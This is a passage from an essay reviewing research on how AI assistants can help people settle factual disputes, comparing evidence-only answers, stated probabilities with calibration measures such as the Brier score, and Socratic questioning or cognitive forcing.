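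Quoting a source can make the answer to a factual dispute easy to check, but only for some claims. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that whatever an AI shows alongside its answer helps only as far as it lets people verify the answer. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm it. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still has to go through the whole review, which may end by calling the film terrible.

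Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, people could verify the AI's answer from what they saw. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known.

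Few disputed claims are as easy to verify as Einstein's birthplace. Claims that something is the biggest, the first or the main cause are harder because the evidence has to cover the alternatives too. For example, one claim in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was that the economy is the top issue for college students, and a passage can verify that only if it compares the economy with other issues. If a quoted passage doesn't support an answer, the answer may still be right.

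Research on groups suggests that verifiable evidence is especially useful when people disagree. Fok and Weld draw on work by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when a group member with the right answer can win over the rest. The members need a common language or set of rules, and enough information to reach the answer. Those who couldn't find it themselves must be able to recognise the right answer when they see it, and the person who found it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them. A short passage from a source both friends trust can meet all these conditions. If they don't trust the same sources, the passage may give them something else to argue about.

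The cost-benefit account also has an awkward consequence for defenders of evidence. As before, let *p* be the share of claims on which the AI is right. Suppose that checking reveals an error with probability *d*, that avoiding a mistake is worth *B* to the user, and that a check costs *c*. If we ignore the risk that checking talks the user out of a correct answer, it is worth the effort when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *B* > *c*

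If checking catches half of all errors, a user finds one mistake for every ten answers checked when the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, but only one for every 40 when it is wrong 5% of the time. Users therefore have less reason to check as assistants improve, and a larger share of the remaining errors will get past them. Fok and Weld accept that checking less can be sensible when the AI is far more accurate than the person.

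### Errors that everyone shares

What is sensible for one user may be bad for a society in which millions of people rely on the same assistant. Suppose five people judge a claim independently and each is right 75% of the time. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

A majority vote is therefore right about 90% of the time, because the five people make different mistakes and usually outvote whoever is wrong.

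Real people fall well short of this. In the DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues used about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. The raters worked separately, but they tended to go wrong on the same sentences. Differences in difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on half of the claims and 55% of the time on the other half. Their average is still 75%, but a majority of five is right only about 80% of the time, because the vote is almost always right on the easy claims but hardly better than one person on the hard ones.

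If a million users accept the same answer from one assistant, they are either all correct or all wrong, so the group is no more likely to be correct than a single user.

The AI alone, at 87.7%, was still more accurate than the human majority, so the argument from shared error doesn't show that verdicts make people less accurate. The concern is that the remaining mistakes become harder to notice. When people judge for themselves, a claim that fools most of them usually leaves a minority who get it right and can object. If everyone takes their answer from one assistant, there is no such minority to give the others a reason to check again.

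People's judgments are also most useful where they differ from the AI's. Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 to people working without help. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. There would have been no gain, small as it is, if those people had adopted the AI's verdicts.

Evidence-only answers preserve some of this independence, because people can read the same passages differently and some will know something the passages leave out. But if an assistant shows everyone the same three passages and misses the best evidence, users' mistakes will again coincide.

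### Whether people look

None of this helps if people ignore the evidence, and most people do when it is behind a link. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on sources, and only about 7% did so for one set of health questions. The 28% figure comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 308 participants each answered four questions with sources attached, and 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. Even then, they answered correctly only 37% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 24% when they didn't click.

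Warren and colleagues removed most of the effort of checking by putting the documents in the same window as the AI's answer. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Easy access probably explains much of the difference from earlier studies, though people may also take fact-checking more seriously than trivia questions.

The experiment had a 3 × 2 × 2 design. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation: reasons for the verdict, reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or a bare restatement of the verdict and certainty score, which served as the "no explanation" condition. Within each group, the AI was right on some claims and wrong on others, and its stated certainty was sometimes above 50% and sometimes below.

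| Type of explanation | Opened every document | Used the AI's answer when it was right | Used the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The figures in the first column are probably the share of participants who opened every document, although Warren and colleagues introduce them as proportions of documents opened. They average about 65%, close to the 64% of participants who opened everything. An explanation seems to have persuaded some people that they had seen enough. It made no clear difference to how often participants used the AI's answer, since the differences in the other two columns are small enough to be due to chance.

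Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may have prevented the overreliance that explanations caused in earlier studies. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than judging whether a claim was true, and choosing more research was easy because they didn't have to do it. The researchers had asked for a true-or-false judgment in their first trial sessions, but people spent so much time on the evidence that they tended to ignore the AI. This result is encouraging for defenders of evidence, though it comes from only three people.

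The setting was also unusual. Participants judged only eight claims, had five minutes at most for each, and earned money for assessing the AI. Warren and colleagues hid the sources' names so that opinions about publishers wouldn't influence the results, and told participants to assume all the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants said they couldn't fully trust evidence without knowing where it came from. They tried to guess the source from the format and language, and some found documents with statistics more credible. Ordinary users who can see the names have better information, but they may dismiss good evidence because they dislike the publisher.

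*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of this study, reports that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% of the time when they didn't. Since the AI was wrong on half of the claims, less agreement could be an improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. People may also have used the evidence because they already doubted the AI. Participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

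People who become more sceptical of an AI's answer may not act on their doubts. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marked the claims that had no support. The researchers trusted the AI less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they changed no more of the AI-written text when editing it. They were short of time, and the extra detail cluttered the screen and made a demanding task harder.

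### Citations that don't support the answer

A list of sources can reassure people who never open them, even when the sources don't support the answer. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four early AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). The engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they accompanied. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. Assistants have changed a great deal since both audits, so neither gives a current error rate.

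A program can catch some of these failures by checking that a page exists and that a quotation appears on it. Deciding whether the quotation supports the answer takes judgment, and the explanation of the tea-bag claim shows that a set of accurate quotations can still mislead.

Users often don't notice when citations are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

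Good sources can have a similar effect. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants felt surer of their own answers when the AI listed sources, including on questions it got wrong, though they also accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

These findings weaken the case for showing links more than the case for showing passages. Users given only a link must trust that the page supports the answer or open it to check, while those shown the passage can at least see whether it is about the right subject.

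### When searching makes things worse

Looking for evidence can leave people more misinformed. In five experiments for *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. Data from participants' browsers showed that the effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. Such results are common in what researchers call data voids, topics on which almost all the available pages are unreliable. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources.

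The people in these experiments did their own searches. An assistant could spare them the worst results by choosing better passages, but it would have to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 13 models, using 132 news sites, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it what figure a particular site had supposedly given, and measured how far the model changed its answer.

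The models judged sources poorly, changing their answers hardly any more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards the truth, but no better at judging sources. Simple instructions, such as telling the model to rate the source's reliability first, helped somewhat.

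The newest model named in the study is GPT-5, and each model received only a site's name and a number. The results therefore don't show how well a current assistant would choose among full articles. They do give assistants a reason to show who published each passage and when, so that users can judge the source themselves. In a data void, the best evidence-only answer may be that no reliable source has covered the claim yet.

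## The case for stating a probability

An assistant that must answer "true" or "false" gives the same kind of answer when no reliable source has covered a claim as it does about the windmill poster, where the evidence is plentiful. If it instead gives the poster's claim a 2% chance of being true and a claim about an hour-old video a 55% chance, the user can see that its view of the video is little better than a guess.

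Probabilities can also help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant judges 100 claims, with a 95% chance of being right on half of them and a 60% chance on the other half. Users who see only the verdicts can know, at best, its overall accuracy of 77.5%. That is just above the 76% at which deferring beat judging from the evidence in the worked example from DeepMind's data, so they do better to accept every verdict. Users who see the probabilities can accept the 50 answers rated 95% and check the evidence for the other 50. If they judge about 73% of those correctly, as the same data suggest, they get about 84 claims right instead of 77 or 78.

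People also have different things at stake. Suppose acting on a claim gains you *B* if it is true and loses you *L* if it is false. On average, you gain by acting when the claim's probability is above *L* / (*B* + *L*). This threshold is 50% for someone who would lose as much as they would gain, and 90% for someone who would lose nine times as much. An assistant that calls a claim "true" when its probability is 70% has chosen a threshold for both of them.

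### How to score a probability

A single claim can't show whether a probability was any good, because a claim rated 70% likely will sometimes be false. Researchers therefore score many probabilities together, often with the Brier score. For *n* claims it is

(1/*n*) × Σ (*s* − *y*)²

where *s* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant rates ten claims 70% likely to be true, and seven of them are. Each true claim adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each false one adds 0.7² = 0.49, for a total of 2.10 and a score of 0.21. An assistant that called all ten certainly true would add nothing for the seven true claims but a full point for each false one, and would score 0.30.

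The score rewards honest probabilities. If a share *q* of the claims is true and the assistant gives them all the probability *s*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on *s*, so the score is lowest when *s* equals *q*. In the example, raising the stated probability from 70% to 90% would worsen the score from 0.21 to 0.25.

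Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. An assistant that gives 70% to each of 100 claims, of which 70 are true, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. A second assistant might give 90% to 50 of the claims, 45 of them true, and 50% to the other 50, 25 of them true. It is equally well calibrated, but it has a better Brier score (0.17 instead of 0.21, where lower is better) because it separates safer claims from riskier ones. Researchers often measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both assistants call every claim true, the first scores 0.5 and the second about 0.74.

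### Three ways to get the number

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for measuring a model's uncertainty into three groups. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings outsiders can't see.

Another method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities of the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions and scaled them to add up to one. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability that it would reply "true". Token probabilities need careful interpretation, because a model may split its probability between "false"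 and "incorrect" even when it is confident in the answer.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers call a claim false, the estimated probability that it is false is 70%. This takes about 20 times as much computing as asking once, and a misconception common in the training text may appear in all 20 answers. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of medical claims, adds that even strong agreement on a label doesn't guarantee that the evidence given for it is complete or comes from the source.

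A long answer may need more than one probability. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits an answer into claims that each make sense on their own and estimates a confidence for each. An answer about the windmill poster could then give separate probabilities for the claims about turbines on good sites and on poor ones.

### How well the numbers match the models' record

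Models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for factual disputes, since people are more likely to argue about those questions.

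Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. This let the researchers vary the difficulty and nothing else. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which the researchers compared with US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability of being within one year, while the true figure was 9.6%. Models that reason before answering did much better overall, with a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual probability after grouping similar confidence levels.

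Newer models differ widely in how good their stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately obscure, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak baseline. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so a probability from a cheap, fast model probably deserves less trust.

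Calibration also seems to depend on the task. On mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model was well calibrated overall, but GPT-5.2's calibration error was only 0.008 when it gave its highest confidence rating. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found a much larger calibration error in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez asked models 41 questions about made-up financial documents, three times each. In one condition, the models had only the relevant documents, and in the other, they had to find these among many others. The table covers answers that the models gave with at least 90% confidence.

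| Model | Documents | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed with others | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mixed with others | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller. A user who knew about a steady gap could easily correct for it by reading 98% as 82%. But when GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it put all 123 answers in the top confidence band. Correcting these probabilities would not help users decide which answers to check, because the numbers are nearly identical.

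A model's stated confidence may also reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, without mentioning a later step in the prompt. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

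Part of a stated 85% seems to reflect how readily the model will stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Confidence could predict the choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness even if it measured only correctness, because a model might estimate its chance of being right, with some error, and withhold any answer that falls below a cut-off. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that answered without reasoning first by removing the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

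Stated confidence still has some value. In those four models, token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But in models that reason before answering, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that these models' uncertainty is spread through the reasoning, so the probability of the final token captures little of it.

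### What people do with displayed uncertainty

People tend to overestimate the accuracy of an AI's answers when they see no sign of uncertainty. In the first part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates were too high and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

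In the second part, 179 people saw explanations in which the AI wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. The wording strongly affected how much people believed the answers. Longer explanations also made people more confident, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, and found that people's estimates in those cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that an assistant can correct some misplaced trust by expressing doubt when it has reason to, though the models are old and no participant used a system that automatically matched its wording to its token probability.

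Hedges can also change what people decide. In a 2024 experiment whose measures Villavicencio and colleagues later adapted, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI that was right half the time. When some of the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", agreement with the AI fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People with no AI got 74.2% of the answers right, so the hedges mostly undid the harm of using an unreliable AI.

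Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer, which is one reason to prefer numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", a difference few writers would expect.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The last group saw uncertain words highlighted in red, based on token probabilities.

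| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Highlighting words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people trusted it more but were no better at telling when it was wrong. This may be because a few red words make the rest of the answer look safe, though the experiment didn't test this.

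The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but it made people less likely to check elsewhere. They opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. The diagram and the single score both made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups.

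These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in method and design. A diagram that lists arguments for and against an answer may discourage people from checking other sources, even without scores. The AI was also often overconfident when it was wrong, because the researchers chose not to select its answers for well-calibrated uncertainty, and better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

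The largest of these experiments found only small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Some saw no indicator, some saw sources, and others saw high or low confidence as a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence beside the sources.

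People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. This is to be expected, since people who know an answer is wrong don't need an estimate of whether it is right. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence.

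Warren and colleagues paired both right and wrong answers with both levels of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether good probabilities help people. It does suggest that people give a number some weight even when it carries no information. The study with the windmill claim had a similar design. In the version Sun reports, people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

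### Knowing the odds without knowing the answer

Even an accurate score can change how much people trust an answer without improving their decisions. Suppose a user learns that the answer to a true-or-false question has a 60% chance of being right. If they have nothing else to go on, they do best to accept it, just as they would at 95%. The score changes their choice only if they have another way of answering that is right more than 60% of the time.

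In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Matching the AI's wording to its confidence improved their estimates of its reliability but didn't make their answers more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes the same problem in an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

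The gain in the opening example depends on the same condition. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 84% only because people could judge 73% of the difficult claims correctly from the evidence. If they had judged only 60% correctly, the probabilities would not have improved accuracy. Gains in practice may also be small. When Jain and colleagues sent the AI's low-confidence sentences to people working alone, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. This use of the score differs from showing it to users beside a verdict, which they tested separately.

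Rewriting the least confident answers so that they sound doubtful can also miss wrong answers that have high confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tried this with three measures of confidence and found that it didn't help raters judge which answers were wrong, since it left many of the wrong answers unchanged.

These problems are a reason to give evidence along with a probability. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A user who sees a score of 60% has reason to check the answer, and a quoted passage lets them do so.

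The objection is also weaker in everyday life than in experiments, because people don't always have to choose an answer. Someone who learns that a claim has a 55% chance of being true can wait for more news, ask a specialist or decide not to share it. Two friends arguing about the claim can agree that neither has won. The experiments on showing uncertainty mostly measured trust, agreement and accuracy, so they would not have captured these benefits.

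### What "70%" refers to

People don't agree on what an AI's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

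In a dispute, "70%" could mean the model's credence (its own estimate of the chance that the claim is true), the share of experts who accept the claim, or a rating of how strong the evidence is. The Brier score tests only the first.

The share of experts who endorse a claim can differ greatly from the probability that it is true. Suppose ten experts judge a claim independently, each is right 60% of the time, and the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If seven call it true and three call it false, the odds that it is true are (0.6 / 0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of about 84%. If all seven relied on the same study, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. An assistant that reports "70% of experts" as "70% likely" would be wrong in both cases, with an estimate that is too low in the first and, if the study is poor, too high in the second.

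Strong evidence can still leave a claim at about 70%. If a claim started with only a 10% chance of being true, evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise that chance to about 69%. But an assistant might also give 70% to a claim it has almost no specific evidence about, because about 70% of similar claims turn out to be true. A single new report could change this second estimate a lot, so the user has much more reason to look for one.

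A probability needs a sentence of explanation. An assistant could write, for example, "There is about a 70% chance that this is true. Most of the trials support it, but they are small, and the largest one found no effect." Two friends who read this would know how far to trust the claim and which trial to look up first.

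## The case for asking questions before answering

Even an assistant that answers with a probability has weighed the evidence for the user, and defenders of asking questions first want users to do that themselves. They argue that people understand a conclusion better when they reach it themselves than when they are told it, and that they keep a skill they can use on the next claim. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) similarly argues that AI at work should act as a provocateur, questioning people's assumptions and offering counterarguments.

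### Being the source of your own judgment

According to the philosopher Catherine Elgin's *Epistemic Agency* (2013), a person may have correct beliefs without being an epistemic agent, someone who is the source of their own judgments and takes responsibility for them. Elgin adapts Kant's idea that moral agents make the laws that bind them. In her account, epistemic agents belong to a community of inquirers who set the standards for good reasons and apply those standards to their own beliefs as well as other people's. They must also be able to give reasons that the other members could accept.

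Someone who has only heard that the windmill poster is false has a true belief, but can't explain why the missing sentences matter if a friend objects that the quotation is genuine.

People can exercise epistemic agency while relying on others, as every scientist does. They can responsibly take an expert's word if they can defend their choice of expert. Zagzebski sets a similar requirement for people who defer. Few users of an AI assistant could meet this requirement, because few know the assistant's track record.

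The claim about skill draws on the way craftspeople train apprentices. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1989), Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman applied this method to reading, writing and mathematics. The teacher first demonstrates the task while thinking aloud, then coaches the student with a lot of support, and gradually withdraws the support as the student improves. Teachers call the support scaffolding and its withdrawal fading.

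An assistant that followed this method would ask a new user every question needed to check a claim. Weeks later it might ask only, "What would you check first?", and eventually it would just comment on checks the user had already made. This works only if the assistant keeps track of what the user can do and the user keeps coming back with similar claims. The experiments described below tested the support but did not gradually withdraw it.

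### A photograph with a false caption

Suppose that in January a user sends an assistant a photograph of cars half under water, captioned "Manchester city centre this morning", and asks whether it is real.

The assistant first asks what in the picture shows where and when it was taken. The user looks again and notices that the steering wheels are on the left and the trees are in full leaf, neither of which fits Manchester in January. The assistant then asks who published the picture. The user finds that the account that posted it is three weeks old and names no photographer.

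Next, the assistant asks what other sources show and explains how to run a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. The user finds the same photograph in a 2021 news report about a flood in Germany. When the assistant asks what they conclude, the user says that the photograph is fake and that Manchester isn't flooded.

Both parts of that conclusion go too far. The photograph is genuine and only the caption is false, and a false caption doesn't show that Manchester is dry. A good question-first assistant would therefore go on to ask what the user would need to see to know whether Manchester had flooded. The user could then check the local news.

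*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing scheme that sorts such questions by what they probe: an unclear idea, an assumption, the reasons and evidence, the consequences, or another point of view. The questions about Manchester are mostly about evidence, which is typical of factual disputes, because users can't find out where a photograph came from just by examining their own beliefs.

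### With a verdict, without one, or after the user's own

Some assistants that ask questions first never give a verdict, so a user who wrongly concludes that the Manchester photograph is fake may leave uncorrected. The guided version of Althea gives no verdict of its own, but it passes on other people's. Churina and colleagues report that when a participant asked about a claim that Duolingo had apologised for a German lesson that called J.K. Rowling mean, Althea showed them that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated the claim true.

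Other assistants ask questions and then give a verdict. The verdict corrects mistakes and lets users compare their reasoning with the assistant's, but users may put less effort into answering the questions if they know a verdict is coming.

In a third approach, the AI asks for the user's answer and then gives its own, without any guidance in between. This is a cognitive forcing function, which is anything that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think before deciding. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. The approach requires much less of the AI than guided questioning does, because the AI can ask "What do you think, and how sure are you?" about any claim.

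### What forcing people to think achieves

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI, which Miller cites to show that people dislike having to think first. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

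Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The others faced one of three forms of cognitive forcing. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
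| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to get the answer right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse in those cases than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy rose by only one point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised it by almost five. The averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%, so forcing probably also led people to reject some good advice.

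The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore good evidence for making people pause, but it doesn't show that asking for their own answer works better than a 30-second delay.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited from forcing. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Among people who enjoy such work less, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, both groups improved by a similar amount.

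Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions work in which forcing made people more inclined to follow a machine uncritically. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) had urged some caution about claims that such a small nudge has a large effect.

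### What guided questions achieve

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct early comparison of asking with telling. Its 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reasons given. Some participants saw an AI's explanation, some saw the same kind of information as a question, and some had no help. For example, the explanation might be "One cold winter doesn't show that the climate has stopped warming," and the question might be "Does one cold winter tell you how the climate is changing?"

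MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people recognised flawed statements significantly better with questions than with explanations or no help. It also reports that the questions made people keener to check other sources, as defenders of asking questions first hope.

However, the AI in this experiment was always right, so its questions never pointed people towards a flaw that wasn't there. The reported gain is for flawed statements, where a question that hints at a problem could help just by making people more suspicious. Judging validity is also only part of settling a factual dispute, because a valid argument can start from a false claim.

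Prompting people to question what they read risks making them suspicious. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that detects fallacies in online comments and suggests questions to search for. The 18 people who tried it became more attentive to the comments but also more cynical about them. Its model detected fallacies with 84% accuracy, so some of that cynicism may have been undeserved.

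*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, a tutor that holds a longer conversation. LFTutor divides what the user writes into a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant, which is the assumption that links the two. In one of the paper's examples, the argument is that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals, and the warrant is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate.

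At each turn, LFTutor checks whether the user has made a new point or repeated an old one. If the point is new, it identifies what the user's argument lacks and chooses whether to clarify the flaw, ask for evidence, challenge an assumption, or, if the argument is complete but still faulty, refute it. Another model checks that the reply follows that choice before the user sees it.

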